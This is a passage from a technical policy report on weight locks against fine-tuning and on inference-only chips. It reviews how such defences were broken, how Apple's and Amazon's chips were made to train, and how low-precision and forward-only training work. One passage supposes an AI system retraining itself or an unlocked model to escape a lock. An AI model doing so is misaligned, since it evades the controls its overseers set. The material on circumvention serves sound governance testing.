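Defences meant to make weights resist further training have generally done worse when other researchers tested them. According to Sakamoto and colleagues, Xiangyu Qi and others showed in 2025 that simple changes to the training settings broke several earlier defences.

Rosati and colleagues tested ten defences on language models whose developers had tried to remove or withhold hazardous knowledge of biology. They fine-tuned each model at up to five learning rates and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. Every defence failed at one or more learning rates. The TAR model stayed near 31% for all 510 steps at the lowest rate, but at each of the other four it passed 60% within about 130 steps on average. At those four rates, the attack took three to seven times as many steps as on an unprotected model, which is still a short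 run. Rosati and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because their paper also presents their own lock, although one of the ten failed defences was also partly their work.

At the highest learning rate, the model that resisted longest of the ten was one whose developers had filtered the biology out of its original training data. It lasted 126 steps on average, compared with 66 for TAR. Recovering knowledge that a model still contains seems easier than teaching it something new.

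Some attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers from protected models without any training, raising the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Such attacks defeat a lock against misuse, but they matter less for preventing self-improvement because they do not make the model more capable.

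### Rewriting and imitating a locked model

The main objection to all these locks is that someone who has the weights can turn the model into an equivalent one that trains normally. This is easiest when the lock relies on an exact mathematical identity. In the example with the factor of 100, they can recover the original weights, (0.5, −1), by multiplying the two layers together.

Rosati and colleagues studied a stronger version of that trick, called SpecDef. It multiplies the effect of a few directions in some of the model's layers by a large factor and adds layers to compensate. With a factor of 10,000 in five layers, Llama 3.1 8B broke down at every learning rate they tried, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Its scores on ordinary tests changed by at most about one percentage point, even with much larger factors. They admit that an attacker could simply merge the added layers with the old ones.

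They also prove that hiding the layers better would not solve the problem. An attacker can spread the large factor over several layers, so that each contains only a modest one. Since 10,000 is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, splitting each locked layer into four brings the factor down to 10 per layer. If the developer raises the factor to 100 million, the attacker needs eight layers instead of four. The model to be trained grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the developer has to raise the factor exponentially to force the attacker to add them. Under standard assumptions about the network, the theorem covers any lock that works by raising the curvature. It concerns only the number of steps, so it does not cover the extra time per step in DLR-Lock.

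No known identity converts DLR-Lock's chains back into ordinary MLPs, so an attacker would have to train replacements that imitate them. Sakamoto and colleagues measured how much compute this takes on Qwen3-0.6B. Among the runs that came close to their best result, the one that used the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, slightly more than the locking had taken and about 50 times as much as an ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving when they stopped, so a full recovery would take more compute. Attackers without the data used for locking did somewhat worse. In a longer test, their models reached a perplexity of 15.7 or 16.1, compared with 15.2 for a model recovered with the original data.

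The compute required would deter someone who wants to fine-tune the model once, but it is small in absolute terms. A single H100, at the rate of roughly 10²² operations a year assumed earlier, could do the work in under seven hours. A model that needed a hundred times as much compute would take the same chip about a month, and both runs would fall far below the draft treaty's threshold for supervision. One person could also unlock the model and share it with everyone else.

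An attacker can also train a new model on the locked model's answers, a method called distillation. This works against every lock because it needs only the answers, which a useful model has to give. It costs far more than fine-tuning, and Sakamoto and colleagues put the cost in the same range as that of training a comparable model from scratch. Distillation is therefore most relevant to companies and states, while the cost might deter an ordinary user.

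A lock protects only the model that contains it. Anyone can still download an unlocked model such as Llama 3.1 8B and train that instead, so a lock is most useful when the locked model is much better than every unlocked one. An AI system that controlled its own machine could also write training data for an unlocked model, or it could try to change its own weights without gradients, which would avoid both DLR-Lock's resource-intensive backward pass and the gate in *Gradient Immunity*. The lock doesn't change the machine, so the chips could run either kind of training as well as before.

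## The case that any machine able to run models can train them

Against the proposals that do change the machine stands the view that hardware cannot separate training from inference, because both use the same arithmetic. The argument has three premises:

1. Inference consists of matrix products and a few simple functions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.
2. The backward pass and the weight update consist of the same kinds of operation.
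3. A machine that can run any model accepts whatever weights and inputs its user supplies.

If all three are true, the user can supply the numbers for each part of a training step, and the machine will compute that part. A machine that can run any model can therefore train one.

### A training step made of layers

The two-weight layer had weights (0.5, −1) and input (2, 1). Its output was 0, and the right answer was 1. Suppose a chip can only run layers, and its user wants to finish the training step on it.

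1. The user runs a layer with the weights (1, −1) on the output and the right answer, (0, 1). The result is 0 − 1 = −1, the slope of the loss.
2. The user loads the old input, (2, 1), as the weights of a layer with one input and two outputs, and feeds in −1. The result is (−2, −1), which is the gradient.
3. The user runs a layer with the weights (1, −0.1) on each old weight and its gradient. The inputs (0.5, −2) give 0.7, and the inputs (−1, −1) give −0.9.
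4. The user loads (0.7, −0.9) as the new weights of the original layer.

The chip has now trained the layer, although it only ran layers forward. In a deeper network, the user would also need the error signal for the previous layer. To get it, the user can load (0.5, −1) as the weights of another layer with one input and two outputs, then feed in −1. The output is (−0.5, 1), the same signal as before.

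The same method works for a batch. Suppose a second example has the input (0, 1) and the right answer 0. The original layer outputs −1, so the slope is again −1. The user loads both inputs as one table of weights and feeds in both slopes, (−1, −1). The layer outputs (−2, −2), which is the sum of the two gradients.

The simple functions are fairly easy to handle. If a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the backward pass has to multiply the error signal by 1 wherever the layer kept a number and by 0 wherever it replaced one, and the user can load those ones and zeros as weights too. Adam, the usual optimiser, needs squares, square roots and division. Language models already use all three to keep their activations within a standard range.

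The drawback is that this method requires far more loading than inference, where a chip can load its weights once and use them for millions of tokens. The user has to load a new table for almost every product and then replace the model's own weights after every update. The argument establishes that training is possible on such a chip, but not how slow it would be.

### The price of a gradient

Computing a gradient could, in principle, take so much more work than a forward pass that nobody would bother to do it on a poorly suited chip. The most obvious method is to nudge each weight in turn and run the model again to see how the loss changes. For a model with 8 billion weights, a single gradient would take 8 billion and one runs, far too many to be practical. The result would also be inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains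 that small nudges increase the rounding error and large ones make the approximation worse.

Working backwards from the error takes far less computation. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that for any function made only of additions and multiplications, the smallest circuit that computes the whole gradient is at most five times as large as the smallest circuit for the function itself. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this the pillar on which modern machine learning relies. Griewank's *On Automatic Differentiation* (1989) gives the same limit for the backward method applied to computer programs. The limit is the same whether a model has two weights or 8 billion.

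A rough count of operations explains the factor of five. Suppose the forward computation multiplies a by b. The backward computation multiplies the product's error signal by b to get the signal for a, and by a to get the signal for b. It then adds each result to a running total, in case a or b also affects the error by another route. One original multiplication therefore needs four extra operations. An addition needs at most two, so the total never exceeds five times the original.

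Training a neural network takes only about three times as much arithmetic as inference, which is below the limit, because the additions in its layers need no extra operations in the backward pass.

The original theorem does not cover functions with sharp corners, such as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which has a corner at zero. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the result to such functions by using a generalised gradient, whose computational overhead is again independent of the number of weights.

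These results support the second premise of the argument and show how much more arithmetic training takes than inference. Inference already takes a third of the arithmetic of training, so limiting a chip's total arithmetic is not enough to make training difficult while still allowing good inference. A designer has to use some other difference between training and inference, such as memory, the loading of weights or the order of operations.

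### A computer that runs every program but one

A broader version of the argument comes from disputes over copyright. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference, Doctorow (2011) warned that the fight over copying would turn out to be a skirmish in a longer war over the general-purpose computer. His central claim, as summarized in the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012), is that no known general-purpose computer can execute "all the programs we can think of except the naughty ones".

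A later talk, *The war on general purpose computers is the war on science* (Doctorow, 2018), describes the general-purpose computer as able to run any program that people can express in symbolic logic. Training is one such program. To exclude it, a manufacturer could either restrict the computer to approved programs, which would stop it from being general-purpose, or try to recognise training in every form a programmer might give it. Disallow lists for AI chips take the second approach, and the difficulty is recognising all of those forms.

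Doctorow's claim is an observation about known computers, and it doesn't prove anything about a chip that was never general-purpose. Many AI chips can do only a limited set of operations. For those chips, the argument from layers matters more because it applies to any chip that can run arbitrary models.

But an AI chip usually works with an ordinary processor that prepares its data and starts its programs, and Doctorow's claim does apply to that processor. The processor can do any training step that the AI chip cannot, though slowly. A machine may therefore be able to train models even if its AI chip fails the test in the third premise.

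### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

The best-documented example of this division of labour involves Apple's Neural Engine, a block of circuits on its chips for running neural networks, mainly for vision, speech and language. Every iPhone chip since 2017 has had one, and over two billion Apple devices now contain it. Developers can reach it only through Core ML, Apple's public software, which automatically assigns each calculation to the Neural Engine, the graphics processor or the ordinary processor.

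Two features make Apple's Neural Engine look like an inference-only chip. First, Core ML offers no way to train on it. Apple does provide on-device fine-tuning, but the backward pass runs on one of the other processors. Second, the engine's compiler copies the weights into the compiled program as constants, which a trainer would have to change at every step.

Kumaresan (March 2026) reported in *Orion* that he had trained a language model with 110 million weights on a Mac with the help of Apple's Neural Engine. He bypassed Core ML and used Apple's private interfaces, which an independent developer known as maderix had reverse-engineered. An earlier project, ANEgpt, had already run forward and backward passes on the engine, but its numbers always became invalid at the second training step. Kumaresan traced this to three software faults and fixed them.

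Kumaresan also catalogued 20 restrictions, 14 of them previously unknown. For example, the engine will not join two tables into one, and it silently ignores the setting that keeps a language model from looking ahead at later tokens. After about 119 compilations, the compiler silently fails until the program restarts. He found a way around each restriction, but he thinks many of them are accidents of the engine's design, so his success is weak evidence about how well a deliberate barrier would work.

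Changing the weights was the slowest part. The first version of Orion recompiled all 60 of the small programs that contained weights at the end of each training step. Each step compiled 72 programs in total, so a second step would have exceeded the limit of 119, and Orion had to restart itself every time. The second version runs the compiler only once, at the beginning. To update the weights, it unloads each compiled program, overwrites the files on disk that hold its weights, and loads it again.

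| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per step | 908 ms | 849 ms |
| Replacing the weights, per step | 4,200 ms | 494 ms |
| Total per step | 5,108 ms | 1,345 ms |
| Time for 1,000 steps | About 85 minutes | About 22 minutes |

A barrier that took up over four fifths of each step therefore shrank by a factor of 8.5 through a change in software alone.

The engine did only part of the training. It ran the forward pass and computed the error signals that travel from layer to layer, which are two of the three matrix products in each layer. The Mac's ordinary processor computed the third, the gradient of the weights, as well as the loss, the Adam update, and the backward pass through the last layer, which was too wide for the engine.

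The model learned very little in those 22 minutes. Its loss fell from 12.3 to 8.9 according to the paper's text, or to 9.6 according to its graph. A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens an equal chance would have a loss of about 10.4, so the training took this model from worse than blind guessing to slightly better. The slower version reached 6.2 in the same number of steps. Kumaresan attributes the gap to the order of the training examples, but the gap is large for such a small cause, and the faster method may have a fault. He tested the system's stability and did not evaluate the trained model on any task.

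The system was also slow, performing about 0.66 trillion operations per second, roughly 3% of the engine's measured peak. At that rate, it would take about 480 years to reach the draft treaty's supervision threshold of 10^22 operations. Nobody has a practical reason to train this way, since Apple's MLX software can train models on the same Mac's graphics processor.

### Training without the ordinary processor

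Orion left open whether the engine could do all of the training. In the reference work *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) reports that it can, at least for small networks. However, he searched the compiler for operations that compute gradients on the engine and found gradient operations only for the graphics processor. He concludes that the engine is inference-only at the level of single operations.

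Bryngelson trained on the engine anyway, using the method in the example with layers. One program computes the forward pass, a second computes the gradients, and a third performs the Adam update, all using ordinary forward operations. For one kind of layer, which slides a small pattern across an image, the engine had no suitable operation for computing the gradient of the weights, so he cut the image into overlapping patches, which turned the calculation into a matrix product.

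He also avoided Orion's slow reloading. His programs treat the weights as inputs, like the text or image a model processes, so the weights can change between steps without recompilation. The update program writes the new weights to the same memory that the next forward pass reads. The ordinary processor supplies only the next batch of examples and the step size.

A small network for reading handwritten digits improved from 8.5% correct to 90.8% after 300 training steps on an M1 chip, and to 90.7% on the newer M5. This is stronger evidence of learning than Orion's, though the task was much easier. Bryngelson's software still lacks gradients for some operations and stops with an error if a model uses one of them. He found no gain in speed over the other processors.

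Apple can change these private interfaces at any time, and both authors warn that their methods may stop working after an update. A company that wanted to prevent training could easily use such updates to block these methods, but only on devices whose owners install them.

### Training on Amazon's inference chip

The second generation of Amazon's Inferentia chip can train models with Amazon's standard tools. In *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand trained an image classifier on a rented server with this chip, using an ordinary training loop with a backward pass and the Adam optimiser.

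The first attempt processed 252 images per second. Storing numbers in a 16-bit format raised this to 395, and copying ten batches to the chip at a time raised it to 1,027. Better compiler settings raised it to 1,093, more than four times the original speed. Rand used random images with arbitrary labels, so the test measured training speed but could not show whether a model learned anything useful.

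This was easy because of the chip's design. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists the same processing core for Inferentia2 and for Trainium, its training chip. In a forum thread titled *TensorFlow for Trainium instances?*, AWS says the main difference is the links between chips. Amazon had therefore put a core that can train models into a chip it sold for inference, presumably because designing one core costs less than designing two.

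The first generation of Inferentia has an older core, and AWS's *Neuron 2.x Introduction at Trn1 GA* states that it supports only inference. That describes the software Amazon provides, and the hardware may or may not be capable of more. Apple's Neural Engine was in the same position until people outside the company wrote their own software for it.

An Inferentia2 server in a data centre matters more to an inspector than a Neural Engine does. The server is, for practical purposes, a training machine with slower links. A Neural Engine can also train models, but so badly that it would hardly matter if someone used it that way.

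### Where the argument stops

The third premise fails for a chip whose weights are part of its wiring, because the user cannot load (2, 1) as the weights of a layer. The premise still holds for any part of the chip that accepts new weights, such as HC1's adapter memory.

A requirement for signed programs leaves all three premises true of the circuits but stops the user from making use of them. Orion's results suggest that a signature should cover the values of the weights. Apple's system identifies each compiled program by a fingerprint, which stayed the same when Orion changed the weights because the program's text and the names of its weights had not changed. If the fingerprint had also covered the weights' values, and the engine had rejected any program with an unknown fingerprint, Orion's method of replacing the files would have failed. Bryngelson's method would still have worked because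 his weights were inputs, so the signing authority would also have to check those inputs or refuse to sign any program that accepts its weights as inputs.

A machine able to run a model may also lack the memory to train it. Baur and Strassen's theorem limits the number of operations but not the storage. A machine can recompute activations instead of storing them, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) notes, but it must still store the weights and the optimiser state. The experiments on Apple's engine never tested this limit. The model in Orion needed about 1.8 GB at 16 bytes per weight, and the Mac had 64 GB.

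Finally, the argument does not show that training would be practical. Anyone who claims that a chip makes training impossible has to rebut it, because one working program refutes that claim. Someone who claims only that training is uneconomic can accept every premise and point to the 480 years. Most supporters of inference-only chips make the second claim, so the dispute is about how large the handicap is and how quickly better software can reduce it. Orion's 8.5-fold difference between two versions of one program suggests that early estimates of a handicap are unreliable.

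### The multiplier inside attention

Computing a gradient on a chip requires multiplying two numbers that both change while the chip is running. The wired circuits of a fixed-weight chip cannot do this, but attention in language models requires the same kind of multiplication, so a fixed-weight chip that runs these models must have other circuits that can do it.

For each new token, attention computes a list of numbers called a query. It multiplies the query by a stored list, called a key, for each earlier token to get that token's score. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and mixes another set of stored lists, called values, in those proportions. The queries, keys and values depend on the text, so the chip cannot have them in its wiring.

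Suppose a user stores the numbers 2 and 1 as two keys and uses −1 as the query. Apart from a constant scaling, the scores are −2 and −1, which is the gradient from the two-weight example. If the chip reveals only the shares, the user can add a third key of 0 and choose the values so that the output lists the shares, which are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Dividing the first two by the third and taking logarithms gives −2 and −1 again.

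So attention can compute the missing product if the user can write chosen numbers into the cache and read the results. This is far harder on a chip where only the wired circuits fill the cache, because the user can influence the keys only by choosing the text. Li's design doesn't need this method, since an ordinary processor computes attention. Bryngelson's training on Apple's engine also supports the general point, because it depends on multiplying two matrices that both change at run time.

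The product alone would not be enough to train much, because the error signal also has to travel back through the wired layers, whose circuits work in only one direction. Attention could compute this backward step too if the cache held a copy of each layer's weights, but a single large layer has millions of weights, and the user would need to know their values. The gradients would also be useful only for weights that can change.

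On a chip like HC1, the most promising target for training would be an adapter near the end of the model, because the error signal has to pass back through few wired layers to reach it. The rewritable tables in the Hardwired-Neuron unit are a much worse target because they are at the beginning of the model, so the signal would have to pass back through every layer. A designer could block most of these possibilities by denying the user direct access to the cache, since users don't need that access for ordinary inference.

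### A test that could settle the dispute

The experiments on Apple's and Amazon's chips do not settle whether a chip can be designed to prevent training, because neither company had tried to do so. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips, and other chips restricted to selected AI activities, among the mechanisms that need early development. The most informative evidence would be a published attempt to train a model on a chip designed to make training impossible or very expensive.

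Such a test would need outside testers, because the defences that developers built into model weights looked much stronger in their own papers than in other people's tests, and the same could easily happen with chips. The testers should have the full design, since a state could probably obtain it, and enough time to write their own compiler. They should report how much it costs to train a given model to a given quality on the restricted chip and on an ordinary one, and count separately the work done by any ordinary processor beside the chip. Without that count, Orion's results would make the engine look more capable of training than they show it to be.

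A single successful training run, at any speed, would refute the claim that the chip cannot train. A government would care more about how much training on the chip costs compared with normal training. If the testers trained a useful model at three times the normal cost, the chip would restrain almost nobody. If training were still a thousand times more expensive after a year of work by good engineers, the claim that the chip makes training uneconomical would look sound for now, but the testers would have to try again whenever a better method appeared.

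A failed attempt to train a model on a chip would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because the next team might succeed. The failure would be most convincing if the testers could name the missing operation or memory and explain why no combination of the remaining operations could replace it. Testers could practise cheaply on the first generation of Inferentia, which Amazon supports only for inference, although its designers probably weren't trying to prevent training.

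## Does low numerical precision stop training?

A designer could leave precise arithmetic out of a chip, because inference tolerates very coarse numbers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia language models, compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On a set of hard science questions, the 4-bit version scored 75.4% and the 16-bit version 76.5%. The models for BitROM, the read-only design described earlier, use only three values for their weights. But training adds up a huge number of tiny corrections, so a chip with only 4-bit or 8-bit numbers might run models well but be unable to train them.

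### How a small update disappears

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent, and the rest hold the digits. The exponent sets the number's scale. Using fewer bits for the digits leaves wider gaps between neighbouring numbers that can be stored.

| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Next number above 1 |
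|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (8 bits, E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

FP4 has room only for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 1 and each training step should add 0.001. The next value above 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078, so the chip rounds 1.001 back to 1. The same thing happens at every step, so after 500 steps the weight is still 1 instead of 1.5. *Clean* (2026), a paper on a memory-saving optimiser, describes the same problem in running averages stored as 8-bit integers and calls it "subtle but fatal".

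### Ways to keep the updates

The simplest remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. The exact value, 1.001, lies 12.8% of the way from 1 to 1.0078, so the chip rounds up with probability 0.128 and otherwise leaves the weight at 1. The average result is then the exact value, 1 + 0.128 × 0.0078 = 1.001. Over 500 steps the weight makes about 64 small jumps and ends up near 1.5, usually within 0.06. *Clean* traces the idea to a 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine. According to *Training with Fewer Bits* (2025), stochastic rounding needs very little extra circuitry because a simple pseudo-random number generator is enough.

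Stochastic rounding gets noisier as the gaps between representable values widen. In FP4, the same weight would jump by 0.5 with probability 0.002 at each step. Over 500 steps it would jump once on average, but more than a third of the time it would not jump at all.

Most developers avoid the problem by keeping the more precise copy of the weights mentioned earlier, called the master copy, usually in FP32. An ordinary processor could hold this copy, as in Kumaresan's experiment on Apple's engine, and send the AI chip only the rounded weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, an FP32 copy would take 32 GB.

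Another method, error feedback, remembers what rounding threw away. In the example, the lost updates add up to 0.004 after four steps. That is more than half the gap, so the weight moves up to 1.0078, and the program subtracts the excess of 0.0038 from later updates. Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, store the lost amounts in one of the optimiser's running averages, so they need no extra memory. They compared several methods on models with 30 million to 800 million weights. These are the results for the largest, where a lower loss is better:

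| Storage of the weights | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 16-bit passes with an FP32 master copy | 2.531 |
| FP8 with an FP32 master copy | 2.534 |
| FP8 only, rounding to nearest | Training failed |
| FP8 only, stochastic rounding | 2.947 |
| FP8 only, error feedback, rounding to nearest | 2.605 |
| FP8 only, error feedback, stochastic rounding | 2.540 |

Without a master copy or error feedback, rounding to nearest failed at every size. With stochastic rounding alone, the largest model was only slightly better than a normally trained model an eighth its size. Error feedback recovered almost all of the lost performance. It also let Nikdan and colleagues fine-tune a model with 16 billion weights stored as 4-bit integers, and the model's test scores were about equal to those of versions with a master copy. However, their optimiser's running averages stayed at higher precision, so the method still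 stores the fine digits, but elsewhere in memory.

### From 16 bits to 4

Training in 16 bits with an FP32 master copy has been standard since about 2017. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits in 2024, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia report, describes 8-bit training as widely adopted. Even lower precision is commercially attractive because Nvidia's newest chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones. Anyone who uses low precision to prevent training is therefore relying on a limit that Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, is working to remove.

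Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes 4-bit numbers more accurate by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 turns the FP4 values into 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on up to 0.03. The scale takes 8 bits per block, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers but adds up the products in FP32. Nvidia's training method also uses stochastic rounding for gradients, and it mixes some numbers together before rounding so that one unusually large value doesn't make the rest of its block less accurate.

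Nvidia used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits. It did somewhat worse than the 8-bit version at coding, but Nvidia thinks that difference may be noise.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The model uses 55 billion weights per token, so the run took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, more than six times the ceiling in the draft treaty. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit methods and combines the best parts of each. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends 4-bit numbers to parts of training that the others leave at higher precision.

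| 4-bit run | Weights | Tokens | How much higher the loss was | What stayed at higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end (against 8-bit) | 16% of the linear layers, attention, master copy, gradients, optimiser state |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% (against 16-bit) | Last 15% of the network, among other parts |
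| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% (against 16-bit) | Last 15% of the network, among other parts |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average (against 16-bit) | Last 15% of the network, attention projections, embeddings and other parts |
| Ding and colleagues | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% (against 16-bit) | 16-bit master copy, part of attention, a small part of each layer |

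The figure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is an estimate because Nvidia did not train the whole model again in 16 bits. Instead, it switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits at three points and compared their progress over the next 74 billion tokens. These gaps are small, though, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a smaller gap for the larger of two models.

In these "4-bit training" runs, most, but not all, of the matrix products use 4 bits. The exceptions seem to matter. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. In the 12-billion-weight study, Nvidia also found that training fails if every linear layer is in FP4, and traced the failure to the last few layers.

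Ding and colleagues came closest to using 4 bits throughout. They applied FP4 to every block of layers and stored the optimiser's running averages in about 5 bits per number, including the scale factors. But they kept the master copy of the weights, three of the seven matrix products in attention, and a narrow correction to each layer in bfloat16. They also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older GPUs and trained on 64 billion tokens, well short of the point where the 8-billion-weight model broke down.

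Nobody appears to have trained a large language model by backpropagation without any high-precision step. Nikdan and colleagues cite work that added up updates in 8-bit integers, but only for small image networks that fit in 256 KB of memory. Evolution strategies, which don't need gradients, have made it possible to train using only integers.

Low precision may also limit how good a model can get. As training goes on, the gradient shrinks but the rounding error stays about the same size. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that 4-bit training becomes less effective once the gradient is smaller than √3 (about 1.7) times the typical rounding error. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a related symptom: after a trillion tokens, a model trained in 4 bits had about three times as many zero gradient entries as the same model trained in 16 bits. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits for the last part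 of training narrows the gap in loss. A company or state could therefore do most of the training on 4-bit chips and finish it on a smaller number of ordinary ones.

### What a designer could still remove

Today's 4-bit training runs depend on circuits that an inference-only chip might lack. The most important are wide accumulators, which add up the products in a matrix multiplication. Inference also needs fairly wide accumulators. Adding 4,096 products of FP4 numbers exactly takes about 21 bits, even before scale factors, so a chip with 8-bit accumulators would probably run models badly.

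A better target would be the sums that training keeps between matrix products, such as the running total of gradients from many examples, because inference has no such totals. During the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* run, Nvidia reduced the running total for the last layer from FP32 to bfloat16 to save time, and training became unstable at around 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia concluded that some small contributions to the gradient had been rounded away, as in the example with 0.001. It fixed the problem by going back to an earlier copy of the model and restoring FP32. A second breakdown, at around 16 trillion tokens, had some other cause, since switching to 16 bits did not fix it.

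If the hardware lacks FP32 addition, a program can keep each total in two bfloat16 numbers. It can store 1.001 as 1 and 0.001, let the small part grow over several steps, and add it to the large part when it is big enough. Nikdan and colleagues mention Collage, a method that uses two bfloat16 numbers this way because of a hardware limit. Using two numbers adds operations, but only a few compared with those in the matrix products.

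Removing stochastic rounding from a chip would do little to prevent training, though the option is attractive to a designer because it would barely affect inference. Error feedback with ordinary rounding brought the 800-million-weight model to within 3% of the normal loss, and an ordinary processor next to the chip can do stochastic rounding in software.

A designer could also narrow the range of exponents, so that small gradients become zero and large values overflow. But programs can multiply the loss by a constant, such as 1,000, which makes every gradient 1,000 times larger, then divide the gradients by that constant before the update. Kumaresan also handled overflow on Apple's engine in software. Inference needs some range too, because a language model's activations include a few very large values. A chip with scale factors fixed in advance for one approved model would be harder to train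 on, since gradients change in size during training, but it would also be harder to use for the next model.

### Building precise numbers out of coarse ones

Software can also make up for missing digits in the matrix products by splitting each number into shorter pieces, multiplying the pieces and adding the results. For example, 47 × 82 can be calculated from the one-digit products 4 × 8, 4 × 2, 7 × 8 and 7 × 2. Shifted into place, they give 3,200 + 80 + 560 + 14 = 3,854. Splitting each number into two pieces takes four products, and splitting each into four takes 16.

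Scientists use this method because AI chips are much faster at coarse arithmetic than at the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations need. The best-known version is the Ozaki scheme, which splits whole matrices. The original scheme needs at least 121 FP8 matrix products to compute one 64-bit product. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) reduces this to 36 by using remainders after division instead of digits, and *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) reports 37 for a similar method.

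Computing a 64-bit product from 37 8-bit products can still be faster than using a chip's 64-bit circuits. Nvidia's B200 performs 37 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026). At 37 8-bit operations for each 64-bit one, its 8-bit circuits could do the equivalent of about 122 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That is over three times the speed of its 64-bit circuits, though splitting and recombining the numbers would use up some of the gain. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) notes that versions of this method using 8-bit integers have already beaten 64-bit hardware on some GPUs.

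Training needs far fewer digits than that. A program could build a 16-bit product from 16 small ones on a chip with only 4-bit integer multipliers. If only the last 15% of a model's layers needed 16-bit products, the matrix products for the whole run would take about 3.3 times as long as in 4 bits throughout. That slowdown would hardly deter a company, let alone a state. Narrow accumulators would require more computation, because the chip must sum the small products without rounding. A program could keep each sum short enough to avoid rounding, but other circuits would then have to combine the sums.

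### Precision as a sign of training

Inspectors might still be able to use precision to tell training from inference if training always used higher precision. Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated the feasibility of this as low because Inflection AI had already trained a large model in FP8. The later 4-bit training runs strengthen their case. An inspector who saw mostly 4-bit multiplications in a data centre could not tell from them whether it was training a model or running one. Seeing FP32 sums would not help either, since Nvidia's chips use them for both.

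Their rating concerns recognising training on chips that offer many formats. Nobody seems to have properly tested the different proposal of a chip that offers only coarse formats. Researchers could simulate such a chip's arithmetic on ordinary GPUs before anyone manufactures it. Ding and colleagues used twice as many machines for their simulated run as for the 16-bit one, so this is feasible for a model of a few billion weights.

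The designer would first have to show that good models run well within the proposed limits, such as 4-bit inputs, 16-bit sums and no stochastic rounding. Testers would then train a model under the same limits, using error feedback, split numbers and anything else they could program, and compare the cost with that of normal training. The run would have to go well past 300 billion tokens, because Agrusa and colleagues found that short tests can end before a late breakdown and that some weaker methods look better at first. If every attempt broke down, the testers would still have to try fine-tuning, which takes far fewer steps and gives rounding errors less time to build up.

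## Can a model be trained with forward passes alone?

Most obstacles to training on an inference-only chip affect the backward pass. Some training methods only run the model forward and measure how well it did. If these methods work well enough, a chip that cannot do backpropagation can still train a model.

### Two runs and a random nudge

The basic method nudges all the weights at once in a random direction and checks whether the loss goes up or down. The example below shows one step for the two-weight layer with weights (0.5, −1), input (2, 1) and right answer 1, using the direction (1, 1) and a nudge of 0.1.

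1. Add the nudge to get the weights (0.6, −0.9). The output is 0.3 and the loss is 0.245.
2. Subtract the nudge from the original weights to get (0.4, −1.1). The output is −0.3 and the loss is 0.845.
3. Divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings: (0.245 − 0.845) / 0.2 = −3. This is the slope along the chosen direction.
4. Multiply the direction by the slope. The result, (−3, −3), is the estimated gradient. The true gradient is (−2, −1).
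5. Take a step of size 0.1 against the estimate. The weights become (0.8, −0.7), and the output moves from 0 to 0.9.

The direction (1, 1) did better than backpropagation, which reached only 0.5 with the same step size, but it was a lucky choice. With (1, −1), the slope is −1 and the estimate is (−1, 1), so the step raises the output only to 0.1 and moves the second weight the wrong way. The average of the two estimates is (−2, −1), which equals the true gradient. A single random direction gives a noisy estimate, but the errors cancel out when the estimates are averaged over many directions.

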